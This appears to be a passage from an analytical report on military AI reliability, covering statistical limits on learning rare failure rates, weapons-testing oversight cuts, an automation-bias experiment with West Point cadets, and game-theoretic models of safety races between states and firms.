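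## How much experience a rare failure takes to reveal

A single hydrogen bomb test could show a government what the weapon would do. Military software is harder to learn about, because a program that fails once in a thousand uses usually looks exactly like one that never fails. Arithmetic mostly determines how long it takes to tell them apart.

### The rule of three

Suppose a navy uses a program to judge whether approaching aircraft are hostile, and the program has been right every time so far. If it fails with probability p on each use, the chance of n uses in a row without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. This chance is 5 per cent when p is about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. Statisticians commonly use this value of p as the 95 per cent upper bound on the failure rate after n uses without a failure. This is the rule of three, and it works well once n is above 30.

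After 300 clean uses, the bound is 1 in 100. Lowering it to 1 in 1,000 takes 3,000 clean uses. If the navy relies on the program 100 times a year in crises (an illustrative and probably high figure), reaching 3,000 uses will take 30 years.

| Failure rate to rule out | Clean uses needed | Years at 100 crisis uses a year |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 300 | 3 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 30 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 300 |

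If one failure occurs, the navy needs about 4,700 uses instead of 3,000 to show that the failure rate is below 1 in 1,000.

The bound means that a program with a failure rate above 3/n would produce such a clean record less than 5 per cent of the time. It doesn't mean that there is a 95 per cent chance of the rate being below 3/n. Nor is it a best guess, since the true rate may be far lower.

Some military software, such as a program that proposes hundreds of targets a day, is used 3,000 times in a week or two. But its record may look clean because failures went unnoticed. If investigators notice one failure in five, 3,000 uses without a known failure show only that the failure rate is below 1 in 200.

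The rule also treats each use as an independent sample from the same range of conditions. An army learns much less from a thousand drone flights over one desert in clear weather than from a thousand flights in varied places. Copies of a program also share its faults, so while a tired pilot usually endangers one aircraft, a software fault can affect every drone that meets the same conditions on the same day.

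### How a clean record misleads

Bayes' rule shows how much a clean record should change somebody's mind. Suppose, again with illustrative numbers, that the navy thinks its program is equally likely to be dangerous, with a failure rate of 1 in 200, or safe, with a rate of 1 in 10,000. At 100 crisis uses a year, the dangerous program would fail every two years on average and the safe one once a century. Now suppose the navy uses the program 300 times and sees no failure.

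If 1,000 programs of each kind went through the same 300 uses, about 970 of the safe ones would have no failures. So would about 222 of the dangerous ones, since 0.995 to the power of 300 is 0.222. Of the 1,192 programs without a failure, 222, or 19 per cent, would be dangerous. The navy should therefore lower its estimate of the probability that its program is dangerous from 50 per cent to 19 per cent.

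That reasoning is sound, but some of the people who use it will still be wrong. A dangerous program passes this test 22 per cent of the time, and a navy whose dangerous program has passed has the same clean record, and the same grounds for confidence, as a navy with a safe one. Lowering the estimated probability that a program is dangerous to 1 per cent would take about 940 clean uses, or more than nine years. If an armed force fields ten unrelated programs that have each passed, the chance that at least one is dangerous is about 87 per cent.

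The result depends heavily on the starting belief. After three years of clean use, an officer who began 90 per cent sure that the program was safe should see a 2.5 per cent chance that it is dangerous, while one who began 90 per cent sure that it was dangerous should still be 67 per cent sure. Both have reasoned correctly from the same record, so it won't settle their disagreement. The officer who began confident that the program was safe is also more likely to be running the programme.

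### Why peacetime use says little about crises

Suppose the program has been used 10,000 times in peacetime and 30 times in crises without a failure. By the rule of three, its peacetime failure rate is below about 1 in 3,300, but its failure rate in a crisis could still be as high as 1 in 10. Reporting only the combined total of 10,030 uses would hide how few of them were in crises.

*War Is from Mars, AI Is from Venus*, an article on military automation, gives reasons to think that crises often differ too much from peacetime for experience from the two to be added together. Machine learning works best with plenty of data on a problem that changes slowly, but wars are rare, differ from one another and change as they go on. Armies can generate training data for some tactical situations on ranges and in exercises, but real combat will still include situations the software wasn't prepared for.

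The article revives an argument by David Parnas, a computer scientist who resigned from an advisory panel on Reagan's missile-defence programme. Programmers had to make assumptions about Soviet missiles and decoys, and the Soviet Union could make some of those assumptions false on the day of battle. Nobody could test the software under realistic conditions before its first real use. Parnas observed that military software usually becomes reliable through repairs in the field. Programmers flew out to ships by helicopter, and in Vietnam people left debugging notes on the walls of trucks that carried computers. A missile attack lasting 30 to 90 minutes would leave no time for such repairs.

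Parnas wrote in the 1980s about software that followed hand-written rules, and modern models cope better with inputs that nobody planned for. But an enemy can still study a model and hold back a new trick until it is needed. The argument is weaker for routine uses. According to the article, military information systems work well on stable problems, so a good peacetime record at predicting which trucks will break down is probably some evidence of how well a system will predict breakdowns in wartime.

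A crisis also changes how people interpret the system's output. An officer who sees a warning of a massive attack on a quiet day has good reason to suspect a fault, but in a crisis she may already expect an attack and find the same false warning plausible. How calmly officers handled false alarms in peacetime is therefore poor evidence of how they would handle one in a crisis, when it would be most dangerous.

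### Starting again with each model

A clean record applies to one version of a program, and armed forces may soon change versions faster than they can build up records. In a January 2026 memorandum on AI, the Pentagon told officials to ensure that vendors can deploy the latest models within 30 days of public release. Forecast International's *The U.S. DoD's AI Acceleration Strategy* (2026) quotes the memorandum as calling this "a primary procurement criterion". *Department of War's Artificial Intelligence-First Agenda* (2026), a summary by the law firm Holland & Knight, adds that officials must report monthly on how fast the department's leading AI projects deploy.

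At 100 crisis uses a year, a model gets about eight in 30 days. The memorandum sets a deadline for making a new model available, but it doesn't require every unit to switch at once. If a unit replaces its model every four months, each model gets about 33 crisis uses, and a perfect record shows only that its failure rate is below about 1 in 11. The unit could continue this way for decades without learning more than that about the model it is using.

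Leading AI companies release new models every few months, while warships and aircraft have often gone years between major software upgrades. Some military software changes faster than either. Updates to Ukraine's Delta, for example, reach fighting units within days. The extent of each change also matters. An engineer who rewrites one routine in an ordinary program can often show that the other routines still work, so most of the program's operating record still counts as evidence of its reliability. A new AI model may answer any input differently, and nobody can list in advance which answers have changed.

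Only part of the record is lost, because the sensors, the operators and the procedures may stay the same. The navy can allow for this by counting each use of the old model as a fraction of a use of the new one. If it thinks an old use is a third as informative as a new one, 900 clean uses of the old model count as 300. The fraction is guesswork, but engineers can improve the guess by running the new model on the old one's stored inputs. This test would quickly expose a new model that gets old cases wrong, but it would not show how a rival would have reacted to a different decision, and it covers only situations that the old model encountered.

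Refusing all updates would be a mistake too, since the old model keeps its known faults and the enemy has longer to find the others. A sensible compromise is to keep the older version where a failure would do the most harm and let the new one build a record on less dangerous work.

### Operational testing

Waiting for experience is slow, so it matters how much armed forces can learn in other ways. In operational testing, ordinary troops try out a system in conditions as close to combat as testers can arrange. This works well for finding common failures. If a program fails once in 20 uses, 60 trials have a 95 per cent chance of exposing the fault. If it fails once in 1,000 uses, testers again need 3,000 trials, and few budgets would cover that many realistic ones.

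But testers can choose their conditions, unlike people waiting for experience. A program might fail on one mission in 1,000 because only one mission in 1,000 involves both fog and jamming, and it nearly always fails when they coincide. A tester who suspects this can jam the program in fog and find the fault within hours. The rule of three limits everyone except a tester who already has the right suspicion. Even then, the test has to be run, and the V-22's developers skipped most of the tests they had planned for the hazard that proved fatal.

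The United States has an independent office to oversee such testing, the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation. Congress created it in 1983, after M16 rifles had malfunctioned in Vietnam and an anti-aircraft gun called the Sergeant York had failed tests. In May 2025 Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, cut the office sharply. He said it did redundant work that slowed the delivery of weapons, and that the changes would save $300 million a year.

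Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026) reports that the office went from 126 civilian posts, 106 of them filled, to 30. Tables in *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026), from Congress's auditor, the Government Accountability Office, add up to only 89 posts before the cut. It isn't clear why the totals differ, but both sources give 30 afterwards. The tables also show a partial recovery, to 45 posts by January 2026. The cyber assessment team had 9 of its original 10 posts, while the land warfare team had 5 of 19.

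The number of weapon programmes on the office's list fell from 265 in the 2024 fiscal year to 173 in 2025. Some of those removed had ended or merged with others. Staff told GAO that, among the remaining programmes, they had taken on more, or ones outside their expertise, and that this made troops more likely to receive weapons with undocumented faults. Breaking Defense mentions gaps in electronic warfare, the field that includes jamming. The Pentagon also ended all of an outside research institute's work for the office, as CBS News reported in *Layoffs loom at Pentagon-funded think tank after Hegseth slashes weapons-testing office*, and the office had reduced access to test data for about two months.

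The Pentagon's fastest-moving weapons efforts get the least oversight. Scanlon (2026), in *Pentagon's push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight*, reports that by February 2026 the office was overseeing only 15 of roughly 110 efforts on a fast-track route that skips some of the usual steps in buying weapons. Some of the office's staff worried that the armed services might use this route to avoid tests. The figures don't separate AI from other weapons, but a new AI system on that route would more likely than not escape the office's oversight.

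The public can also see less of what the testers find. By the end of July 2026, the test office had removed its unclassified annual reports from its website, according to a letter to Hegseth from the Office of Senator Warren (2026). Members of Congress have demanded an explanation, as Terrill (2026) reports in *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns*.

Hegseth's complaint about slowness is partly justified. GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2025) found that the Pentagon could get weapons into service faster by copying leading companies, which test repeatedly as they develop a product. GAO made 13 recommendations, and the lawmakers' letter claims that by August 2026 the Pentagon had addressed none of them. Scanlon notes that GAO found a risk rather than a confirmed case of a faulty weapon reaching troops. This is only slightly reassuring, because a year is a short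 time for a rare fault to appear and the people who would have looked for it have left.

### Red teams, simulations and exercises

A red team attacks a system as an enemy would. It might paint a truck so that the software classifies it as an ambulance, or feed the program false radar tracks. One success proves that a weakness exists, so a red team can find in a week what ordinary use might not reveal in ten years. It can't measure how often the weakness would matter, because its attacks aren't a random sample of what happens in war. For the same reason, 300 failed attacks don't justify a bound of 1 in 100 on the failure rate. They show only that this team found no weakness with the time and ideas it had, and a real enemy may have more of both.

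Simulation can make up for a shortage of real trials, since a computer can run 3,000 imaginary crises overnight with different weather, sensors and enemy tactics. But these runs measure the failure rate in the simulated world, and extra runs can't correct a wrong assumption about the real one. Suppose there is a one in ten chance that the simulator leaves out the conditions in which the dangerous program fails, so that the program looks just like a safe one. If a navy initially thinks the program is equally likely to be dangerous or safe, no number of successful runs can lower its estimate of the chance of danger below about 9 per cent. Past a certain point, the navy would do better to spend its money on making the simulator more realistic.

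Exercises can reveal problems that no test of the software alone would, such as a crew misreading a display or two headquarters giving the program conflicting instructions. The US Army found the flaws in its Pentomic divisions without taking them to war. But exercises lack the stress of a real war, and the officers playing the enemy often trained at the same schools as the officers they are fighting. Exercises also happen only a few times a year, so they add little to the number of uses without a failure.

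Exercises and simulations are themselves risky when they share equipment with the live system. In 1979, for example, a training scenario appeared on NORAD's warning screens.

### Near misses

Civil aviation has probably done more than any other industry to learn from failures that hurt nobody, but the American system for reporting them began with a crash. In December 1974, the crew of an airliner nearing Washington in bad weather misunderstood what their approach clearance allowed and hit a mountain in Virginia, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a crew from another airline had made the same mistake and narrowly missed the mountain. That airline warned its own pilots, but no system existed for warning pilots at other airlines.

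NASA has run a confidential reporting system for pilots and others in aviation since 1976. NASA suits the job because it has no power to punish them. It removes names from the reports, and the aviation regulator generally waives penalties for unintentional violations that people report within ten days.

Near misses help because they are more common than disasters. Suppose a program causes ten near misses for every disaster. If 300 uses pass without a near miss, the rule of three puts the near-miss rate below 1 in 100, and so the disaster rate below 1 in 1,000. The navy then learns in three years what would otherwise take 30. This works only if the ratio is about right and people report nearly all near misses.

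Armed forces could collect a lot of this evidence with little effort by having the software log a near miss whenever an officer rejects a target it wrongly proposed. But if automation bias leads an officer to approve a wrong target and nobody checks the site, the log records a success. Fewer rejections could therefore mean that the software has improved or that officers have stopped checking its proposals. An army would have to inspect a random sample of approvals to know which.

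Military habits also discourage honest reporting. Petrov received a reprimand even though he was right that the 1983 alarm was false. Pilots report their own mistakes partly because they expect better treatment. Secrecy is easier to justify in an armed force than in an airline, because an enemy could use a list of near misses to find weaknesses, but an armed force can still share reports internally.

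### Training and the West Point experiment

Training may help people catch a program's failures, though it doesn't show how often the program fails. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) reports a May 2025 test for automation bias among 236 cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point. The cadets used the shape of an aircraft's wings and tail to decide whether it was friendly or hostile. After five practice rounds they did ten more, with 7 or 10 seconds for each and some of the features partly or fully hidden.

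In most rounds, a cadet gave an answer, received advice supposedly from an AI or a human analyst, and could then change the answer. The survey described the adviser as either extensively tested or still in testing, and the advice was right or wrong at random. The researchers compared the cadets with 702 people who had done the same task in a 2022 survey in nine countries, all of whom were 25 or younger and had attended university.

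The main results come from the easier rounds with AI advice, where participants could check the answer for themselves.

| | Cadets | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Rounds counted | 516 | 1,592 |
| Switched to a wrong AI answer | 3.9% | 9.0% |
| Did not switch to a right AI answer | 44.4% | 45.1% |

These percentages are shares of all rounds counted, including those in which the AI was right. When the AI was wrong, cadets had about an 8 per cent chance of following it and the public about 18 per cent, according to the researchers' statistical model. If the same held in war, which is a big assumption, an AI that was wrong once in 200 uses would mislead people like the cadets about once in 2,400 uses and people like the public about once in 1,100.

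Kahn and colleagues interpret the last row of the table as algorithm aversion, the tendency to reject good advice from a machine, but this seems doubtful. The 236 cadets each played five easier rounds, and four of the nine experimental conditions included AI advice, so about 524 rounds should have had it. That is close to the 516 counted, so the count appears to include rounds in which the AI agreed with the cadet's first answer and there was nothing to switch. If so, many of the rounds treated as rejections were ones in which the cadet and the AI agreed. Rejecting good advice can still be dangerous. According to the researchers, the Vincennes's Aegis system had correctly identified the Iranian airliner as civilian, and the crew overrode it.

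The result on automation bias is stronger, but it doesn't prove that training works. The cadets weren't randomly assigned to West Point, and ChatGPT came out between the two surveys. The cadets were also much better at the task. They got 77 per cent of the practice rounds right, while the public got 52 per cent, barely better than guessing between two answers. People who are guessing have good reason to take advice. The difference remained after the researchers adjusted for practice scores, but they acknowledge that they can't prove training caused it.

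Bad advice was probably easier to resist in the experiment than it would be in a headquarters, because the cadets committed to an answer before they saw the AI's, whereas targeting software usually makes its proposal first. An army could have officers record their own view before they see the software's proposal, though this would slow them down somewhat. The experiment also couldn't measure errors of omission, in which people miss something because the machine failed to flag it. Such errors matter a good deal for early warning.

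Rare failures are especially hard to train for. Kahn and colleagues cite a review by David Lyell and Enrico Coiera, which found that people make more errors of automation bias with a consistently accurate machine than with one whose accuracy varies. Operators may therefore get worse at catching a program's remaining mistakes as it improves. Trainers can counter this by adding deliberate errors to exercises, so that officers see more failures than the program would normally produce.

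The cadets changed their answers 8.5 per cent of the time when the survey described the adviser as extensively tested, and 4.6 per cent when it described the adviser as still in testing. The public barely distinguished between the two. The cadets were right to give more weight to the tested adviser, provided the description was true. But an officer can't tell from the words "extensively tested" whether a program went through 300 trials or 3,000, or whether anyone tried it in fog.

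## When rivals deploy before the risks are understood

A navy that knows its new software needs another year of testing may still put it on its ships because it expects its rival not to wait. Both navies may end up worse off than if they had both waited, and neither can fix this by being the only one to wait. Economists and political scientists study such problems with games, simplified models in which each player does what is best for itself given what it expects the other to do. A pair of strategies is an equilibrium if neither player could do better by changing only its own strategy. Some games have both good and bad equilibria, so two cautious governments can get stuck in a bad one.

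### A leader and a laggard

*Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022), a preliminary working paper, models two states competing for a decisive military advantage. Each state has one of three levels of knowledge about a technology and can see the other's level. In each round, a state can wait, deploy the most powerful version it knows how to build, or deploy a weaker version that it understands better. The more powerful version is more likely to win but also more likely to cause a disaster that hurts both states. After each round, each state has a fixed chance of moving up a level. The first state to reach the top level can deploy safely and win.

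The winner scores 0 and the loser scores −e, where e measures hostility and lies between 0 and 1. A disaster gives both states −1, so even bitter enemies would rather lose the race than suffer a disaster.

Take a laggard that is sure to lose if it waits. Suppose that deploying gives it a 39 per cent chance of winning, an 11 per cent chance of causing a disaster and a 50 per cent chance of achieving nothing and losing anyway. If e is 0.2, waiting costs it 0.20 and deploying costs 0.11 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.21, so it waits. If e is 0.3, waiting costs 0.30 and deploying costs 0.26, so it gambles. (In the full model the leader may deploy too, which complicates the sums but leaves the laggard with the same trade-off.)

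A close race isn't always the most dangerous kind. In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a laggard that is only moderately hostile, or not very capable, leaves the risky technology alone unless it catches up, so the danger rises as the gap closes. But a very hostile laggard that isn't far behind cuts corners to gamble for an advantage. If it catches up, the danger falls because it can compete with a version it understands better. Stafford and colleagues add that the leader may respond to a reckless laggard by taking more risk itself, to end the race before the laggard causes a disaster.

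Safety research can backfire in this model. In one example, the states are only mildly hostile, and the most powerful version either can build has a 21 per cent chance of causing a disaster each time. Both can hold back, using a weaker version only if the laggard catches up, and the chance that the race ends in disaster is about 4 per cent. If engineers cut the risk from the most powerful version to 16 per cent, both states deploy it straight away, and the chance that the race ends in disaster rises to about 17 per cent. Further safety improvements would lower it again. Bitter enemies may already be using the most powerful version, in which case making it safer helps from the start.

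Stafford and colleagues think something similar could happen with autonomous weapons, if partial improvements lead governments to believe the weapons are safe enough while substantial risks remain. By contrast, reducing hostility never makes the race in their model more dangerous. Their main results also hold when a disaster harms only the state that caused it, as when a software fault brings down an air force's own planes.

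The weakest assumption is that one successful deployment settles the race. Stafford and colleagues call their assumptions about how the race ends crucial, and they expect a race to look quite different if it ends only when one side gives up. Military AI competition has no obvious end point. A better targeting program may give an army an advantage for some months, until the enemy copies it or learns to fool it. A side that has fallen behind therefore has less reason to take risks now if it can hope to catch up later.

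### Knowing how strong the rival is

Real governments can't easily judge the quality of each other's software. In *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023) ask whether governments would be safer if they could.

In the model, two states each have a fixed capability and choose a safety level between 0 and 1. A state's performance is its capability minus its safety level. The better performer is more likely to win, and only the winner deploys the technology. If the winner's safety level is 0.8, the deployment has an 80 per cent chance of success and a 20 per cent chance of causing a disaster for both states. A state receives 1 if its own deployment succeeds, 1 − η if its rival's does, and 0 if there is a disaster, where η measures hostility.

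The value of a small lead depends on a parameter m, which Emery-Xu and colleagues call decisiveness. A state that outperforms its rival by d wins with probability 1/(1 + exp(−md)). A lead of 0.1 therefore gives it a 65 per cent chance of winning if m is 6, and a 99 per cent chance if m is 50.

If the race is extremely decisive and everyone knows both capabilities, the leader chooses a safety level equal to the gap in capability divided by η, up to a maximum of 1. With η at 0.9, a gap of 0.9 allows the leader to be perfectly safe. A gap of 0.45 leads to a 50 per cent chance of disaster, and a gap of 0.09 to a 90 per cent chance. The leader accepts such a risk because it can see how close its rival is.

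If each state knows only its own capability, a strong one can assume that it is probably ahead and be careful, while a weak one cuts corners. If they then learn each other's capabilities, they compete less if they are far apart but may abandon caution if they are close. Emery-Xu and colleagues find that this knowledge makes the race more dangerous overall only when the race is very decisive. In one example, public knowledge is safer until m reaches about 6, and private knowledge is safer after that. Having no knowledge of even their own capabilities is at least as safe as private knowledge, because neither state can tell whether cutting corners would gain it anything.

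Decisiveness can change as scientists learn what works. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of how much uranium a bomb would need ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and physicists in rival countries were still publishing important results. By 1942, American and British officials could forecast fairly well when a bomb would be ready, and secrecy and speed had become more important. The United States conducted its first test in 1945 although some of its physicists still worried that the explosion might ignite the atmosphere.

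Military AI is probably not very decisive now. If Scharre is right that a laboratory lead of six to twelve months gives no military advantage, then on this model the United States and China would be safer if they knew more about each other's systems. That could change if one new capability, such as finding submarines, suddenly mattered a lot.

Emery-Xu and colleagues also illustrate the model with Cold War races, but less convincingly. In 1957 Khrushchev boasted that Soviet factories were turning out missiles like sausages, and the US Air Force privately believed the Soviet Union was far ahead. The United States built missiles fast, and by 1961 it had 40 to the Soviet Union's 4. Emery-Xu and colleagues suggest that the United States might have held back if Soviet leaders had backed up their boasts. But if it had seen hundreds of Soviet missiles, it would surely have built its own. The example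 also shows how quickly a country built missiles, but not which precautions it skipped.

One extension fits armed forces better, because it lets the loser's carelessness cause a disaster too. If both states' safety counts equally, η is 0.9 and neither state knows its own or its rival's capabilities, each chooses a safety level as much as 45 per cent lower than when only the winner's safety counts. This is because a state's caution slows only that state, while its rival shares the benefit.

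The model assumes that each state knows exactly what chance of disaster it has accepted, even if it knows nothing about the other states. In practice, an army whose program has been used 300 times without a disaster can't tell whether it has chosen a safety level of 0.99 or 0.9999.

### When a stop takes time to notice

At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, said in response to a question that he thought he would support a pause if every competitor paused too. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, agreed but thought an enforceable agreement would be very hard to reach. In *Racing to Ruin* (July 2026), Fudenberg and Koh begin with this exchange and ask why such an agreement would be hard to reach.

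In the model, two firms develop a technology at the same speed until each decides to stop for good. A firm's profit rises with its own progress and falls with its rival's. While either firm is still developing, there is some risk of a disaster that permanently ends both firms' profits. If the risk is small compared with the profit from continuing, each firm continues whatever the other does. If the risk is large, each firm wants to stop, but only if the other stops too.

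This isn't much of a problem when each firm can see immediately when the other stops. Beyond some point, either firm would stop if its rival did. Each firm knows this, so each knows that stopping would end the race, and neither goes past that point.

Suppose news of a stop takes a random time to arrive. The firm that stops first falls behind and remains exposed to disaster until its rival notices. Fudenberg and Koh illustrate the effect with an example in which, with time measured in years, disaster strikes after one year of racing on average and firms discount future profit at 10 per cent a year. Each year of a firm's own progress raises its profit at a rate of 50 per cent, and each year of its rival's progress lowers it at a rate of 25 per cent. The table gives the value of each course of action to one firm, as a multiple of its current yearly profit.

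| Course of action | Value |
|---|---|
| Both stop now | 10.0 |
| Stop first; rival notices after 1 year on average | 4.7 |
| Stop first; rival notices after 15 years on average | 1.2 |
| Stop first; rival never notices | 0.7 |
| Both race until disaster | 1.2 |

A firm does better by stopping first than by racing if the average detection lag is under 15 years. If the lag is longer, endless racing can sustain itself, because each firm expects the other to continue and neither gains by stopping alone. Racing forever makes disaster certain eventually. A longer lag doesn't guarantee this outcome, because better ones also remain possible.

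The fifteen-year limit depends on the values assumed. The general limit is (λ − α + β)/(rα), where λ is the yearly disaster rate, r is the discount rate, α is a firm's gain from its own progress and β is its loss from its rival's. If λ falls from 1 to 0.6 and r doubles to 20 per cent, the limit drops to 3.5 years. Firms find it easier to stop when the technology is more dangerous, because racing is worth less, and harder when they are impatient.

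Even when detection is well within the limit, each firm would rather its rival stopped first, so both may overrun the point where they would have stopped with perfect information. Fudenberg and Koh show that, under fairly general conditions, the expected overrun shrinks roughly in proportion to the lag once detection is fast.

Faster detection can also do harm at first, if the firms distrust each other. Suppose each thinks there is only an 8 per cent chance that its rival is the kind of firm that would ever stop. With the numbers in the table, three things can happen:

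- If news takes more than about 28 months on average, two willing firms can both stop now. Each could hold out for proof that the other has stopped, but waiting that long is too dangerous.
- If news takes between about 7 and 28 months, holding out for proof becomes worthwhile. Both firms hold out, neither stops, and every equilibrium ends in disaster.
- If news takes less than about 7 months, stopping first is worth the gamble, because a willing rival would soon follow.

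So two firms that cut the lag from three years to one could destroy the restraint they had, though in this example the conditions for that are narrow. Faster detection rules out every outcome except endless racing only if each firm puts the chance that its rival would ever stop at between about 7 and 12 per cent. Governments with a little more trust than that wouldn't have this problem.

The assumption that stopping is permanent and removes the danger fits military AI badly. An army could turn off the autonomous mode on its drones and restore it with an update the next day. Fudenberg and Koh acknowledge that their limit on how far the race goes no longer holds if firms can restart. They also consider technology that stays dangerous after development stops, as a deployed weapon would. Firms then face the existing risk whether or not they stop, so even a severe risk gives them no reason to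 stop unless it might grow.

### Progress that a rival cannot see

*Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, September 2026) drops both of those assumptions. In its model, two firms can speed up, slow down or pause at any time, and technology that has advanced faster than safety remains dangerous during a pause.

Each firm chooses a speed between 0 and 1. Safety knowledge advances at a fixed speed, g, which is less than 1. There is no danger until the more advanced firm gets ahead of safety knowledge, and then both firms face a risk of disaster. The firms are pacing if they both advance at speed g, level with safety knowledge, and racing if they both advance at speed 1.

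Suppose any technology that is ahead of safety has a constant disaster rate λ, and there are no secrets. The results then depend on two cutoffs. If λ is below (1 − g)(α − β), the firms can't sustain pacing, because racing is more profitable for both of them even after allowing for the danger. If λ is above (1 − g)α, racing forever isn't an equilibrium, because a firm would gain by slowing down even if its rival never did. Between the cutoffs, both pacing and racing are equilibria, and which one occurs depends on what the firms expect of each other.

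Secrecy makes pacing harder. Suppose a firm can hide its progress for a time L, until it deploys the result. If the firm races while its rival keeps pace with safety, it gains 1 − g per unit of time and leads by L(1 − g) when the rival finds out. With g at 0.5 and L at two years, the lead equals one year of development at full speed. The rival can then race too, but it can't close the gap.

Fudenberg and Koh show that, between the cutoffs, pacing survives only if L is no longer than a limit L*, at which cheating is worth exactly as much as pacing. With a constant disaster rate, the limit can be written out. Let c = r − α + βg + λ and d = r − α + β + λ. Per unit of initial profit, pacing is worth P = 1/(r − g(α − β)). Cheating is worth

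(1 − exp(−cL))/c + exp(−cL)/d.

The first term is the profit before the rival finds out, and the second is the profit from the open race afterwards. Setting the total equal to P gives

L* = (1/c) × ln[(1/c − 1/d)/(1/c − P)].

The next table uses illustrative numbers: g = 0.5, α = 0.2, β = 0.1 and r = 0.15 a year.

| Yearly disaster rate when ahead of safety | Longest hidden period that allows pacing |
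|---|---|
| Below 5% | None; pacing fails even without secrets |
| 6% | 2.1 years |
| 7.5% | 6.3 years |
| 9% | 14.1 years |
| 10% or more | Any length |

Greater danger makes restraint easier, as it did in the July paper. Raising the disaster rate from 6% to 9% increases the tolerable hidden period almost sevenfold.

Fudenberg and Koh suggest that firms could shorten the hidden period by letting an outside evaluator track their internal progress. A government would find it much harder to let a rival's inspectors into its weapons laboratories. Both their papers are about firms, and they say only that the results may also apply to states such as the United States and China.

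States might do better than firms in one respect. The model assumes that α is larger than β, so both firms profit when both advance, but two armies that improve equally may gain nothing against each other. As β rises towards α, the lower cutoff falls towards zero, and the 2.1 years in the table rises to about 5.3. But a firm that falls behind loses profit, while a state may fear losing a war and value a secret lead far more than these figures reflect.

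The model's weakest assumption is that safety knowledge advances at a fixed speed, which both players can see and neither can change. Slower development might slow learning about safety if it leaves engineers with fewer new systems to study. If g fell from 0.5 to 0.2 in the example, the lower cutoff would rise from 5 to 8 per cent. Two firms facing a disaster rate of 7.5 per cent could then no longer sustain pacing, even with no secrets.

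### An arms race with late restraint

Lewis Fry Richardson, a British scientist who studied the causes of war, described arms races with equations in which states simply react to each other, rather than look ahead as players in game theory do. Each state arms faster when its rival has more weapons and more slowly when it has more of its own. A small change to his equations illustrates what might happen if restraint comes late. The numbers used here are made up and are not estimates for any real rivalry.

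Let x and y be the forces of two states:

dx/dt = k·y(t) − a·x(t − τ) + h

dy/dt = k·x(t) − a·y(t − τ) + h

Here k is how strongly each state reacts to its rival, and h is the rate at which it would arm even if neither had any weapons. The middle term is restraint, with strength a. It depends on the forces the state had τ years ago, because experience with a weapon takes that long to change the state's behavior. Each state sees its rival's forces without delay.

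If a is greater than k, each state's forces have a steady level of h/(a − k), which is 50 when a = 0.5, k = 0.3 and h = 10 a year. Without a delay, forces that start above or below 50 settle at that level. If k is greater than a, the forces grow without limit even when restraint is immediate, so a delay matters most for a rivalry that would otherwise stabilize.

To find the longest delay that still lets forces settle, add the two equations together and let z be the distance of the combined forces from their steady level. Then

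dz/dt = k·z(t) − a·z(t − τ).

At the limit, z neither dies away nor grows but keeps swinging at the same size, like cos(ωt). Putting this into the equation gives

−ω sin(ωt) = k cos(ωt) − a cos(ωt)cos(ωτ) − a sin(ωt)sin(ωτ).

This has to hold at every moment, so the cosine terms must balance and so must the sine terms:

- a cos(ωτ) = k
- a sin(ωτ) = ω

Squaring both lines and adding them gives a² = k² + ω², so ω = √(a² − k²). The first line then gives the limit:

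τ = arccos(k/a)/√(a² − k²).

With a = 0.5 and k = 0.3, ω is 0.4, arccos(0.6) is 0.927, and the limit is 2.3 years. (The gap between the two states' forces has a limit of its own, but at 5.5 years it comes later.)

With a two-year delay, the forces overshoot the steady level, but each peak is only about two-fifths as far above it as the last. With a three-year delay, each peak is nearly five times as far above it as the last. Both states base their restraint on the forces of three years earlier, so they build too much when those earlier forces were smaller and cut too much when they were larger. An army in Horowitz's trust gap, put off by early accidents, could overcorrect in a similar way.

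Stronger restraint doesn't solve this, because it makes each state overcorrect more. If a doubles to 1, the limit falls from 2.3 years to 1.3. For any k between 0 and a, the limit lies between 1/a and π/(2a), so it depends much more on how sharply states restrain themselves than on how sharply they react to each other. A government that learns slowly might do better adjusting its forces gradually than making drastic cuts after a scandal.

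The pattern changes if each state also has a detection lag, seeing its rival's forces only as they were τ years ago. The combined forces now settle for any delay up to 7.9 years, but the gap between the two states swings more and more widely once the delay passes 2.0 years. The rivals then take turns overtaking each other instead of rising and falling together.

The equations are crude. They eventually give negative force levels when the swings grow, which is impossible. The states also follow the same rule forever, however badly it works, while a real government might notice the cycle and break it. Steady force levels are not enough for arms-race stability, because either state might still gain from a further build-up.

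### What the lags measure

These models all concern time or information, but they don't all have the same kind of lag.

| Model | What takes time | Kind of lag |
|---|---|---|
| Stafford and colleagues | Reaching the next level of knowledge | Learning by waiting |
| Emery-Xu and colleagues | Nothing, since each state chooses once | None |
| Fudenberg and Koh, July | Noticing that a rival has stopped | Detection lag |
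| Fudenberg and Koh, September | Noticing that a rival has sped up | Detection lag |
| Richardson with a delay | Cutting back in response to experience | Learning lag |

None of the four games contains a learning lag, because no player has to use a technology to learn how dangerous it is. The game by Stafford and colleagues comes closest, but its states learn as fast by waiting as by deploying. If a fault appears only under an enemy's jamming, a state that waits may learn nothing about it, so waiting is worth less. Each state might then hope that its rival will deploy first and make the mistakes. That would encourage restraint for a while, though European armies learned little from watching Japan's losses in Manchuria.

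The September model roughly illustrates how the two kinds of lag could interact. Suppose the true disaster rate is 9 per cent a year. Two governments that knew this could keep pace with safety even if each could hide its progress for 14 years. But if early systems have clean records and both governments believe the rate is 4 per cent, they will race even if each can see everything the other does. Better surveillance would not help until their estimate of the danger changed.

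Even after the governments learned the true rate, a long detection lag could stop them from acting on it, although in this example the lag would have to be very long. If the true rate were 6 per cent, a lag of three years would be enough. Governments can also overestimate the rate. Two governments that put it at 9 per cent when it is 4 could restrain each other for years, at least until they learned from experience that the technology was safer than they had feared.

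## What military AI in use has taught so far

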